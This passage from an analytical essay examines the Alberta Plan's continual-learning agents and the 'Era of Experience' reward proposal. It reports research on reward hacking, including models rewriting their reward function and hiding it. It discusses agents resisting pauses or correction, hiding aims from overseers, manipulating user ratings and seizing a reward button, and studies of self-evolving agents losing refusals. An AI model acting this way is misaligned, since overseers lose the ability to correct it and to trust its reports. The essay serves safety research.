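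Even if the count were changed, the agent could still have a reason to resist a pause. Suppose it had doubled its reward by corrupting a clock, and the operators used pauses to repair clocks. It would then lose reward after every pause, even though the pause itself did not reduce its reward.

### Small agents with a way to cheat

Recent experiments test parts of this argument. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a simple grid world. Besides the reward for finishing, each agent had three "needs": to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need h started at 0.5 and grew over time. The agent's drive was the sum of the squares,

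D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²,

and it earned extra reward whenever D fell and lost reward whenever D rose. Since D started at 0.75 and could not go below zero, no agent could earn more than 0.75 from its needs in one episode. A capped reward like this ought to be hard to exploit.

Metoyer then gave some agents an action that reset all three needs to zero. Only 2 of 80 training runs with this action learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, the number fell from 20 of 20 to none. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a similar drop, from 20 of 20 successful runs to 4, with internal rewards found by an automated search.

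These agents weren't maximising reward, however. Metoyer calculated that on all 200 layouts sampled for each task, an agent could get more reward by finishing the task than by not finishing it. The best strategy was to press the reset once or twice and then go to the goal. The agents never learned this, and their behaviour stayed close to random. The experiment is weak evidence about Cohen's competent planner, but it shows that access to its own reward can stop a weak agent from learning. A penalty of 0.1 per press restored learning in every run of the key-and-door task, while a penalty of 0.01 restored it in only 3 of 20. Sutton suggests that an agent could reward itself for learning progress. This would create another internal signal of the same sort, and someone would have to check whether the agent could trigger it without learning anything.

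Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, studied cheating that does increase an agent's reward. In one of their four grid worlds, the agent was supposed to push a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gave a false reward of 5, and a standard learner moved the box down to collect it. In one of three simulated robot tasks, an arm earned a false reward of 50 by staying in a small region for 15 frames in a row, which it was unlikely to discover through random movements. The standard learners still ended up exploiting the false rewards across the seven tasks, each run ten times.

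Their remedy makes the agent check surprising experiences before learning from them. The agent forecasts its behaviour with and without learning from the experience, and scores both forecasts by its current values. If the forecast with learning scores lower, it discards the experience. Agents with this check did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. But they needed a starting set of experience unaffected by the loophole, which in the grid worlds came from versions without it. For an Alberta agent this would mean a protected early period, which conflicts with temporal uniformity.

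### Language models

The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes the evidence on reward hacking in language models as a weak positive signal. In one of the two studies it assesses, Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were easier and easier to cheat at. Some models then rewrote their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do. According to *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026), this happened in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those the model tried to hide it. Further training against cheating did not eliminate the behaviour.

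*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) reports an experiment in which two small models graded their own work. When the grades determined their reward, the models inflated them without becoming more accurate, especially on summaries, where quality is hard to judge. They inflated the grades less when the grades didn't affect the reward.

These results show that trained networks can turn to the reward channel when they have access to it, but we can infer little about Alberta agents from the rates. Language models were trained on a lot of text about graders, rewards and cheating, whereas an Alberta agent would have to discover all this from its own experience. The review also stresses that the conditions were artificial. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes current models as mostly trying to please the grader without ulterior motives, which is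 very different from trying to replace it.

*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* cites a study that found no evidence of language models seeking reward beyond the current episode. This is the most reassuring result for language models, because a model that seeks reward only within the current episode has little reason to resist being switched off after the episode ends. It is also the result that applies least to the agents the Alberta Plan aims to build. Their problem never ends, so any shutdown would come while they were still seeking reward.

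### Do agents come to want reward?

Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, objects to picturing an AI as an agent that wants reward. In 1902 the government in Hanoi paid people for rat tails, and some of them began farming rats. Safety researchers often cite this as an example of reward hacking. Turner points out that those people already wanted money, whereas an AI doesn't start out wanting reward, and reward only updates it. The same objection applies to the grizzly example, because the bear wanted fish before anyone trained it.

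Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever the agent was doing beforehand, and that the agent may come to pursue something other than reward. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that earned reward for collecting a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. The agent had learned the wrong goal, but that goal was not reward itself.

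Cohen answers with a thought experiment about an agent that gets 50 tries at each of a long series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to treat the score as evidence of what counts as success, guess what produces it and act on the guess. That amounts to deliberately maximising reward. Cohen adds that an agent that found this strategy useful in games would consider it elsewhere and find that it worked there too. He regards the matter as settled, which seems too strong. The argument works for an agent that must keep learning new tasks from reward, but a router that only ever does one task may never need such a general strategy.

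Turner's side also points out that people learn partly from dopamine but don't devote their lives to maximising it. Cohen replies that people are born with many of their desires, so they are not pure reinforcement learners. An Alberta agent would be much closer to one, so the human example is weaker evidence that it wouldn't try to maximise its reward.

The plan's design settles part of this dispute, because predicted reward directly guides its agent's planning. But the agent can only predict from what its model has learned. If a router has always earned reward by keeping queues short, its model will associate reward with short queues and may not include the clock. The router will then act just like one whose goal is short queues. Turner's objection holds as long as the model stays that way. If the clock fails and the reward jumps, a continual learner will immediately start updating its predictions.

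It is hard to tell from behaviour alone which goal an agent has learned. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) notes that a model pursuing the grader's approval and one pursuing the intended goal act identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The paper tests a language model by changing what it believes about the grader, so that the grader's approval and the intended goal conflict, and seeing which one the model follows. This kind of test might be easier with an Alberta agent, because it has an explicit model of reward. A researcher could edit that model to predict high reward for corrupting the clock and watch what the agent does.

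Learned goals can also depend on circumstances. Che (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, found that language models which had learned to follow a visible reward channel behaved safely again once the channel was hidden. Hiding the channel from an Alberta agent would be difficult because the agent predicts reward as part of planning. Goals other than reward could also cause trouble. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes an AI that wants to be deployed regardless of reward. Such an agent would not care about the clock, but it would still have a reason to resist being replaced.

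### Agents too weak to take over

Cohen accepts the objection that an agent unable to take over the world would find tampering a poor way to earn reward over the long term. He told Hear This Idea that people would switch off such an agent if it did anything that looked bad. For example, if a router corrupted its clock, its users would have a slow network and an engineer would fix the router. The objection seems right for agents like the ones Sutton's group can build today.

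Developers could also reduce an AI's incentive to tamper. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that an AI's unintended preferences, especially for reward, may be easy to satisfy. Developers could satisfy these preferences as long as they did not catch the AI doing anything dangerous. This should work best on an agent that mainly values near-term reward. An agent that maximises its average reward forever would still gain from ensuring the rewards never stopped.

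Weak agents can tamper if someone puts the means within reach, as Metoyer's did, but they can't get away with it. Moderately capable agents might therefore give useful warnings, because they would try to tamper and people would catch them. But a continual learner also learns from being caught. It might learn to leave the clock alone always, or only while an engineer is watching, and the two would look the same until it had a chance to tamper unobserved.

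## The proposal to correct an agent's reward as it learns

Engineers who catch a router corrupting its clock can repair the clock or change what earns the router reward. Silver and Sutton (2025) sketch a way to make such changes throughout an agent's life in a few paragraphs of a book chapter, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. This proposal is the closest thing to a safety plan that Sutton's school has produced. David Silver, then at Google DeepMind, had led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. Bowling and Pilarski are not co-authors of the chapter. Silver and Sutton thank Rohin Shah, the lead author of DeepMind's safety agenda, for comments, but that doesn't mean he agrees with them.

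### Rewards built from measurements

Developers typically train a language model on the judgments of people who rate an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton think this limits what the model can learn, because it cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure what actually happened. A health assistant's reward might come from its user's resting heart rate, and a science agent's from the tested strength of a new material. People's opinions also count as grounded if they come afterwards, such as a report on whether a cake was tasty from someone who has eaten it, rather than an expert's guess from the recipe.

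A single measurement would make a poor goal for a general assistant, since different users want different things. The proposed solution works like this:

1. The user states a goal in ordinary words, such as "improve my fitness".
2. A neural network, which serves as the reward function, selects relevant measurements and combines them into one number.
3. The agent learns, mostly on its own, to make that number as high as possible.
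4. The user reports how satisfied she is, and the network adjusts its choice of measurements or the way it combines them.

The last two steps repeat for as long as the agent runs. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation, because the upper level optimises the user's feedback and the lower level optimises the measurements.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network starts with

reward = steps in thousands + hours of sleep.

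The agent could encourage long evening walks, which give the user 16,000 steps and 6 hours of sleep a day, for a reward of 22. Or it could encourage shorter walks and early nights, which give her 10,000 steps and 8 hours, for a reward of 18. It learns to encourage the long walks. She is soon exhausted and reports that she is unhappy, so the network raises the weight on sleep from 1 to 4. Long walks now earn 16 + 4 × 6 = 40 and shorter walks with early nights earn 10 + 4 × 8 = 42, so the agent switches to encouraging those. Any weight above 3 would have caused the switch.

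The Alberta Plan gave human input low priority because the supply of it doesn't grow with computing power. This design avoids that objection because a few ratings can direct a lot of independent learning. It also addresses what designers can do about a badly chosen reward, a question the plan left out.

But the chapter has little detail. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post from August 2026, argues that it doesn't specify which observations should become rewards, which should take priority when two conflict, or how the agent should use later evidence to revise what it has learned. These gaps matter even in the fitness example, where a low rating doesn't show whether the user is short of sleep, has sore knees or finds the walks boring.

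### The risks and benefits Silver and Sutton see

Silver and Sutton discuss danger more openly than the Alberta Plan does. They expect that agents pursuing long-term goals on their own will give people fewer chances to step in, and will therefore require "a high bar of trust and responsibility". They also say that AI may become harder to interpret as it moves away from human ways of thinking. They mention misuse and job losses, and accept that a safe transition will take further research.

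They list some possible benefits alongside these risks. An agent that keeps learning can adjust to a pandemic or to broken hardware, while a fixed system would carry on as before. The learning agent could also notice that it was causing people concern or distress and change its behaviour.

Even if an agent can notice distress, how it responds depends on its reward. If a user's distress lowers the reward, the agent gains by ending the distress, which it could do either by behaving better or by hiding what it has done from the user. The hardware example also carries a risk. A pause imposed by operators may look much like a fault to the agent, so an agent that has learned to work around faults might learn to work around pauses.

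The chapter's second benefit is that people can correct a bad reward by trial and error. If an agent were making too many paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward function well before it used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton compare this to the way people set goals for each other and revise them when someone games the system, and they concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". The comparison works only while the person who set the goal can still change it. If a sales manager's staff are abusing a bonus scheme, she can rewrite it because they cannot stop her.

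They also argue that physical experience takes time, which may slow AI's improvement of itself. Even if AI designs a new drug, for example, the trials cannot finish overnight. This point matters because a slow trial stays slow whatever the agent is trying to achieve, but it applies only to progress that needs the physical world. One of the chapter's main examples of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. It needed no physical trials, and much research on learning algorithms also consists of running software.

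### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who has worked for years on agents of this kind, replied the same month in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that the most powerful future AIs will be reinforcement learners and not language models, but he thinks the proposed rewards would produce something like a sociopath, an agent that cooperates with people only while it benefits.

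Part of Byrnes's argument is about specification gaming, in which an agent earns reward for behaviour its designers didn't want. In the video game *Coast Runners*, an agent learned to score points by driving its boat in circles instead of following the course. Byrnes points out that a fitness agent could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker. In the example above, this might record 40,000 steps while she slept for 8 hours, for a reward of 40 + 32 = 72. As long as steps have any positive weight, the shaker earns more than walking does for the same amount of sleep. A weight of zero would remove the agent's incentive to use the shaker, but also its incentive to encourage walking. Its reward would then depend on sleep alone, which it could increase by drugging her.

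Byrnes extends this to the whole design. He imagines a network that sets the weights on a hundred measurements, guided by two buttons marked "good" and "bad", and calls the range of possible rewards "a 100-dimensional snake pit". Choosing among them doesn't help if they all encourage something dangerous. He admits that he is filling in a vague description, and his examples don't prove that every possible reward is dangerous. The network could, for example, use a fitness test at a clinic, which a paint shaker couldn't fool. But a capable agent might corrupt the clinic, just as Byrnes imagines an agent bribing or threatening a Spanish examiner to raise a student's mark.

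His other concern is goal misgeneralisation, as with the agent that ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. An agent's value function may overrate an unfamiliar plan. Usually the agent tries the plan, receives less reward than expected and corrects the estimate. The correction comes too late if the plan was for the agent to copy itself to another computer or edit its own reward function.

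Byrnes illustrates this with people who refuse an addictive drug even though their brains would reward them for taking it. Some people with an opioid addiction even take naltrexone, which in effect edits their reward function to agree with their values. This is admirable in a person, but a programmer who relied on the reward function to control an agent would be alarmed if the agent did the same.

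### Why people and chatbots are poor guides

Byrnes thinks the decency of most people and the apparent friendliness of today's chatbots are misleading guides to how such an agent would behave, though they will lead many readers to find this picture too bleak. Most people have innate social drives that make them care about others and want to fit in. Someone without these drives who sees a man queueing for ice cream learns only that queueing is a way to get ice cream. In the same way, an agent could learn to understand people's wishes very well without wanting to fulfil them.

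Pre-training a chatbot's language model to predict human text makes it behave somewhat like the people who wrote the text, without any reward for doing so. Byrnes therefore accepts the apparent niceness of current language models as some evidence of safety. An agent that learned nearly everything from reward would not inherit this behaviour. His argument is weaker for an agent that starts as a language model and then learns from experience, at least until the later learning overrides what it learned in pre-training.

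### When debugging stops working

Developers already deal with bad rewards by trial and error. They train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if they dislike the result, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for quite a while and to produce impressive demonstrations and large profits.

Byrnes thinks correcting an agent's reward as it learns will fail once agents plan well enough to anticipate the correction and hide their aims until nobody can stop them. Bengio and colleagues also warn of agents hiding their aims in this way. Meanwhile, an agent might acquire money and move copies of itself out of its programmers' reach. People might catch clumsier agents first, but Byrnes fears that developers would train away the visible misbehaviour and believe they had solved the problem.

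The two-level reward automates much of this loop by replacing some of the programmers' edits with users' ratings. Corrections become quicker and take less work, but users still can't correct behaviour they don't see.

### Feedback as a target

In remarks on DeepMind's podcast that Byrnes reproduces, Silver described a system whose overall goal is to support human well-being. He said that if its paperclips began to cause distress, the system would detect this and change how it combined its measurements. He added that he did not claim to have the answers, and that getting this right would take an enormous amount of research.

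Byrnes replies that such a system would gain by manipulating the signals of well-being. It could force people to give good ratings, or change the people so that they showed less distress. Both are reward tampering, as in the clock example, except that the system tampers with people instead of a clock.

The chapter leaves open a detail that determines how directly the agent gains. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton suggest that one could treat human feedback as the agent's single overall reward and the measurements as a means of obtaining it. The agent would then benefit from any good rating, regardless of how it got the rating.

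Alternatively, the ratings might only change the weights, while the agent pursues whatever the weights reward. Whether it wants to be corrected would then depend on which weights it uses to judge future outcomes. If the fitness agent uses today's weights, the paint shaker is worth 72 and the honest plan 42, so it has a reason to hide the shaker, because it loses 30 if the user finds it and corrects the reward. If the agent uses whatever weights will apply later, it has a reason to steer the user's ratings towards a reward that is easy to earn. Neither method gives it a reason to want her feedback to be accurate.

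### Could early feedback settle the agent's values?

Several readers discussed these points in the comments below the post. One doubted that forced ratings were a realistic danger, because a weak agent that tried to bully people would get bad ratings, and by the time it was strong enough to succeed, it might have learned to value something else. This commenter was more worried that the agent would learn some complicated stand-in for reward, which would go wrong in unfamiliar situations.

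Byrnes answered with the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. It learns early that losing its queen is bad, but later discovers that sacrificing it can win the game. Similarly, humans invented video games and fentanyl long after their innate rewards had evolved, and found both highly rewarding. An agent able to run companies or do original science would have to be good at finding such unexpected strategies.

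His own drug example is the best support for the objection, however. A person can understand how heroin works and still refuse it for life. An agent with an equally firm aversion to manipulating people might never try it, and so never learn that it brings reward. Byrnes accepts that errors in the reward and errors in what the agent learns from it could in theory cancel out like this, but he thinks this is unlikely to happen by luck. Silver and Sutton offer no method for making it happen. A continual learner would also have to resist manipulating people every time, because one successful attempt would begin to change its values.

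Byrnes thinks continual learning does have an advantage here, because an agent that keeps learning will usually discover its mistaken values by acting on them, unless the action is irreversible or the agent deliberately avoids finding out. The commenter objected that experience never settles some questions, such as what kinds of sentient beings to create in the distant future. The two eventually agreed that no one can write a reward function reliable enough to judge an AI's behaviour all the way to superintelligence.

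### The reward button

Another commenter hoped that specification gaming would hinder progress on AI's abilities as well as on its safety. If a million AI researchers were rewarded for papers that look good, they would write such papers even though the ideas in them didn't work, and progress would stall until people learned to specify rewards properly. The same methods might then help to specify human values.

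Byrnes thinks companies could get around this by giving a person a reward button. The person would tell the agent to earn a billion dollars, and press the button only after the money had arrived and they had checked that nothing was wrong. They wouldn't need to know how the agent did it, just as people can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. The agent would have to learn from very infrequent rewards, but Byrnes expects developers to build agents that can do this anyway on the way to general intelligence. This would work until the agent could seize the button, and locking the button in a guarded bunker would only postpone that.

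He expects the agent to want whatever has regularly come just before reward, in this case the pressing of the button. The agent might not want to open the wall and short-circuit the wire behind it, but it would still want to control the button. So his argument would still hold even if Turner is right that reinforcement learners don't generally come to want reward itself.

The button is a reason to doubt that commercial pressure will force companies to solve the problem, since they could make a great deal of money without solving it. Byrnes would not trust the button for safety research, because the agent would learn to write arguments that convinced the person pressing it, and people have often found wrong arguments about AI safety convincing. The commenter thought that in many fields checking a solution is much easier than finding one. They did not resolve this disagreement, but it matters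 for the two-level reward, which also depends on people being able to tell good work from bad.

A third commenter imagined Silver replying that the sketch is not sufficient, but that researchers will have time to improve it before agents can do irreparable damage. Byrnes answered that nobody can know the problem is solvable until someone solves it. He guesses that it is solvable, since some people are both very capable and kind. If it isn't, he wrote, the research could only produce "a recipe for summoning demons". He would consider it a big step forward if Silver called the problem unsolved, and Silver's remarks on the podcast come fairly close to that.

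### Byrnes and Sutton since April 2025

Byrnes has not softened his view. He subtitled a June 2025 post "Technical alignment is hard" and titled a February 2026 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI) "Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI". In the discussion he also predicted a fast takeoff that would need little computing power, though he offered no argument for it there. If he is right about the takeoff, developers would have far less time for trial and error than Carmack expects.

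In December 2025 Byrnes called for a field of "Reward Function Design". In his own research, he looks for ideas in human social instincts, which he thinks reward people partly for what they are thinking. In a commenter's example, one button makes a rabbit vanish painlessly, another makes it vanish in pain, and whoever presses either will forget having done so. Most people would choose the painless button even though they would feel the same afterwards. The measurements that Silver and Sutton list, such as sleep and exam results, would not capture this kind of motive. Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to build such a motive into a machine.

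Sutton and Byrnes exchanged replies on X that April. Sutton presented ideas from the chapter at Amii's annual conference, and the institute published the talk as *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025). He discussed the era of experience with Patel that September. Sutton doesn't seem to have worked out the two-level reward in more detail. His later suggestion that agents should earn reward for learning is a different idea, and would give an agent no information about what its user wants.

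Sutton has also questioned why people worry at all. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, he said of threatening AIs that "they don't even exist yet". Byrnes answers that the chapter itself predicts the abilities of future agents from their algorithms, and that people can reason about their motives in the same way. According to *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), Sutton blamed the fear on "certain organizations and people that benefit from it" when he spoke in Shanghai in September 2025. Even if some people do benefit, that doesn't address the paint shaker example.

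### Silver's company

Silver left DeepMind and in January 2026 became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April, Europe's largest seed round ever. Silver has endorsed the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so he takes the danger seriously. It is less clear what his company plans to do about that risk, or whether it has kept the 2025 proposal.

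Silver told WIRED, in *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, that a superintelligence should discover new forms of science, technology, government or economics for itself. That aim would make the proposal harder to carry out. The chapter's fitness and Spanish examples each involve one user who has a personal goal and can report whether she is satisfied. A new form of government would affect millions of people who disagree, and someone would have to decide whose feedback counted.

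Ineffable also plans to skip pre-training. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience. Their firm, Sequoia Capital, is investing in the company. Such an agent would lack the human tendencies that Byrnes counts in favour of today's language models. It would also need another way to learn what a user means by "improve my fitness", unless Ineffable gave the reward network the human data that it withholds from the agent.

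## What continual learning does to tests made for fixed models

Developers need to find out how an agent behaves before people depend on it, whatever its reward. Language model developers do much of this before release by testing a finished model for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour. They compare the results with thresholds, and then release the model, add safeguards or hold it back. Outside auditors may repeat the tests. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda based on a conference with participants from 11 countries, describes major deployment decisions as based on such assessments. It treats monitoring after release as a separate area of research.

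Tests made for fixed models are useful because people later use the same system that was tested. If a model refuses 99 out of 100 dangerous requests in the laboratory and its weights stay the same, it should refuse about 99 out of 100 similar requests after release. Users will still find failures that the testers missed, but those failures already existed during testing. A continual learner's weights keep changing after the test, so it can develop new failures that no tester could have found.

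### Approval, audits, copies and rollback

Under temporal uniformity, an agent has no finished version to approve. Developers could test it the day before they hand it over, but the result would apply only to the agent as it was that day. Oak's turnover of skills would make such results outdated sooner. An option that testers checked in March might be replaced by an untested one by May.

An agent that learns at every step also learns from auditors' questions, so auditing changes it. Auditors can avoid this by testing a copy with learning switched off. Those tests show how the agent behaves now, but not what it will learn next. Letting the copy continue to learn in a simulation would show only one of many possible futures.

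Learned behaviour can change very quickly. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied deep-network agents playing Atari games. A single update typically changed an agent's preferred action in about 10 per cent of all states. They asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change that large would take, and the median guess was 1,000. In *Pong*, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5 per cent of states after the agent had stopped improving. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) explains that training a network on one batch of experience also alters its outputs for states outside that batch.

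Much of this churn is probably harmless, since the *Pong* agent kept playing well. But an auditor comparing last week's agent with this week's, action by action, would find differences everywhere and have to work out which mattered. Schaul and colleagues found far less churn when only a linear layer kept learning, so the problem should be smaller in the plan's Step 1 than in the deep networks of later steps.

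Copies of an agent that keeps learning also diverge. One test of a fixed model covers every copy of it, but a thousand identical Alberta routers installed in different networks would become different systems. Auditors could test a sample to estimate how many had gone wrong, but they could not clear any particular router without testing it.

Developers who discover a fault can restore an earlier version of the system. A fixed model then stays as it was, but a continual learner starts learning again, and if it learned the fault from its users and its reward, it can learn it from them again. Freezing the restored version would prevent this, but it would also give up the continual learning that is the point of the plan.

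### A disposition after fifty updates

The plan's Step 1 shows how quickly a tested disposition can disappear. Take the simplest case, with one input fixed at 1 and no noise. Sutton and colleagues treat a constant input as a separate offset *b*, which the learner updates by the rule

b ← b + α (y* − b),

where y* is the current target and α is the step size. Suppose that *b* measures how strongly a router tends to wait for an engineer's approval before making a risky change. It starts at 1, the value its testers approved. In use, waiting causes delays, so experience always supplies a target of 0.

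Each update multiplies the gap between *b* and its target by 1 − α, so after *n* updates the fraction of the gap that remains is

(1 − α)ⁿ.

With a step size of 0.1, each update keeps 90 per cent of the gap, so about 0.5 per cent (0.9⁵⁰) of the original disposition is left after 50 updates. With a step size of 0.001, about 95 per cent is left.

However, the smaller step size only delays the loss. If the target stays at 0, the disposition falls to 0.5 per cent after about 5,270 updates instead of 50. A router that made ten updates a second would reach that level in just under nine minutes.

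A small step size isn't always safer. If the router had started with a dangerous habit and experience was correcting it, a step size of 0.001 would leave the habit in place much longer than 0.1 would.

The plan leaves the choice of step sizes to a learning algorithm. Sutton and colleagues intend to build on one called IDBD, which raises a weight's step size when its recent corrections have mostly gone in the same direction. In this example they all do, so IDBD would tend to speed up the loss of the disposition. If the corrections kept changing direction, IDBD would lower the step size and the disposition would last longer. Learned step sizes could therefore either protect a safe disposition or erase it, because the rule responds only to errors and has no information about which weights matter for safety.

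A real agent's caution would probably depend on many weights, and its experience would rarely push consistently in one direction. The example shows what the rule permits, but experiments are needed to find out whether that happens in practice.

### Agents that learn from their own records

Most of the experiments use language models. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that change themselves by retraining their model, storing memories, making tools or reorganising their workflow (the sequence of steps they follow in a task).

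All four kinds of change made agents less safe. One coding agent initially refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code. Once it had its own summary of lessons from three rounds of ordinary programming problems, it refused 54.4 per cent, although its weights had not changed. Agents that made and reused their own tools did so unsafely in 65.5 per cent of trials, averaged over eight models and 25 test cases. In the workflow experiment, the refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The new workflow, which generated three answers and combined them, looked harmless, but it sometimes favoured the most detailed answer even when that was also the most harmful.

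Regular checks can miss a decline in safety if it happens suddenly. When Shao and colleagues tested two self-training models every 10 steps over 200 steps, safety declined gradually. But a customer-service agent with a growing memory behaved well for 50 rounds, so a check at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. The agent was tested in a single simulated scenario with ten questions, so the result shows that sudden failure is possible but not how common it is.

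The repairs only partly worked. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original rate. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that agents can become less safe even when they learn only from harmless tasks. They let agents based on seven language models store experience from such tasks, and all seven then carried out more harmful requests. On a test of web-browsing agents, the share of harmful requests that GPT-4o carried out rose from 37 to 50 per cent.

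A longer prompt alone might have caused this, so Zhao and colleagues also replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was then 38 per cent, compared with 51 per cent with experience gathered during operation, so the content of that experience was evidently responsible. Records of completed tasks describe how to get things done but contain little about when to refuse. No model recovered its original safety on its own, even in runs of up to 800 steps. Adding memories of refusals helped, but the agents then also refused harmless requests.

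*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that save procedures as written skills, which play a role similar to Oak's options. In one example, a user asks an agent to write a script that sends private settings files to an outside address, and to save it as the team's standard. Much later, somebody asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent sends out the private files again. The second request is harmless, so a tester who saw only that request would have no reason to suspect anything.

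Mao and colleagues ran 21 combinations of agents and learning methods through 25 sequences of 21 tasks, some malicious and some harmless. Every combination saved unsafe skills, and 15 later did harm in a new session with only harmless tasks. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1 to 1.5 per cent.

This doesn't contradict Zhao's result, because the two teams measured different things. After the agents' harmless practice, Zhao's team gave them harmful requests, while Mao's team gave them harmless ones. Harmless experience seems to make agents more willing to obey a harmful request, but it seldom leads them to do harm that nobody asked for.

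It is uncertain how much of this applies to Alberta agents. The language models had already been trained to refuse, and experience could wear that habit away, but an Alberta agent would have such a habit only if someone gave it one. Most of these agents also changed by adding text to their prompts rather than by adjusting weights, and all of Mao's combinations ran on the same underlying model. Still, the common mechanism of keeping whatever worked and reusing it elsewhere is very close to what Oak is meant to do.

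### Forgetting a rule that has not changed

Research on simulated robots is closer to the plan because the robots learn from reward. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) gave the robots changing tasks but kept the safety rule fixed. Two running robots had to stay below a speed limit while they lost legs and got them back. A robot arm had to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a mug of coffee.

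One of the algorithms, constrained policy optimisation, is designed to obey safety limits. When the task changed from the faucet to the button, the arm began to tip the mug much more often, and it did so again when the button task returned. The rule did not change, and the algorithm received a penalty signal whenever it broke the rule, but it still had to relearn to avoid breaking it. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* (2025) had reported a milder problem with the same algorithm. In that study, it kept its violations minor but forgot how to perform well.

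Coursey and colleagues tried two remedies that discourage changes to weights important in earlier tasks. Their results are relevant to the hope that small step sizes might preserve a safe disposition.

The first remedy also subtracts five times the safety penalty from the reward. It avoided the jump in violations, but the arm completed only 14 per cent of its tasks, compared with 85 per cent under constrained policy optimisation. The second leaves the reward unchanged and most strongly protects the weights that mattered while the agent was behaving safely. It counts each past moment in proportion to 1/(c + 1), where *c* is the safety penalty at that moment. On one running robot, the average total penalty was 6,293 with this weighting and 6,423 with ordinary weight protection, a tiny difference given how much the runs varied. Slowing change in the apparently safe parts of a network may therefore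 not be enough to keep it safe.

These experiments used only five random seeds per algorithm, and the tasks changed abruptly. The algorithms were standard, and the new methods Sutton's group is developing might forget less. On the other hand, the experimenters assumed that the agent knows when its task has changed, but an Alberta agent would have to notice for itself.

### Further training that leaves safety intact

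Further training doesn't always make a model less safe. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of improving language models at mathematics and programming: supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a sum is right. They gave the models harmful requests before and after training and scored the answers from 0 (safe) to 4. Supervised fine-tuning raised the average score by 0.83, while reinforcement learning lowered it by only 0.02.

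This is good news for anyone who wants agents to learn from reward, although the results varied somewhat around the average. On the largest of the five sets of requests, one 32-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 9.9 per cent of the time before reinforcement learning and 15.7 per cent afterwards.

The method also has a built-in anchor. It maximises

average correctness − β × (distance from the reference model),

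where the reference model is a fixed copy from before the training and β sets how strongly the penalty holds the new model near it. Cho and colleagues prove that average safety stays the same if the correctness of the model's various kinds of answer is statistically independent of their safety. An Alberta agent has no fixed reference model, and its reward may not be independent of safety at all. A router that earns more reward by skipping an engineer's approval is an obvious case.

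Shao's team saw a gradual decline in self-training models, including one that also practised on programming problems it set itself. Practising on problems with checkable answers does not seem to be enough on its own to keep a model safe.

### Correcting an agent in use

Fixed models also have a serious weakness, because they repeat their mistakes. If a fixed model gives dangerous advice about a medicine, it can give the same advice to every user who asks until its developers retrain it or add a filter. A trick that works on one copy will probably work on the others. The tests also become outdated as the world changes, even though the model stays the same. A continual learner could respond to a correction the same day. In the Step 1 example, a step size of 0.1 would remove 99.5 per cent of a bad habit in 50 corrections.

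Mao's experiments provide the best evidence that correction during use can work. Their system, SafeEvolve, checks a skill when the agent saves it, removes unsafe steps, and retires skills that later lead to harm. On one agent, it cut harm in the new session from 21.3 to 4.0 per cent, but it also cut the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 53.3 to 40.7 per cent. A gentler version replaces a skill only if the repaired one still works on harmless tasks. With that version, harm fell to 5.3 per cent and the agent completed 52.0 per cent of its harmless tasks. Without retirement, unsafe skills came back into use twice as often.

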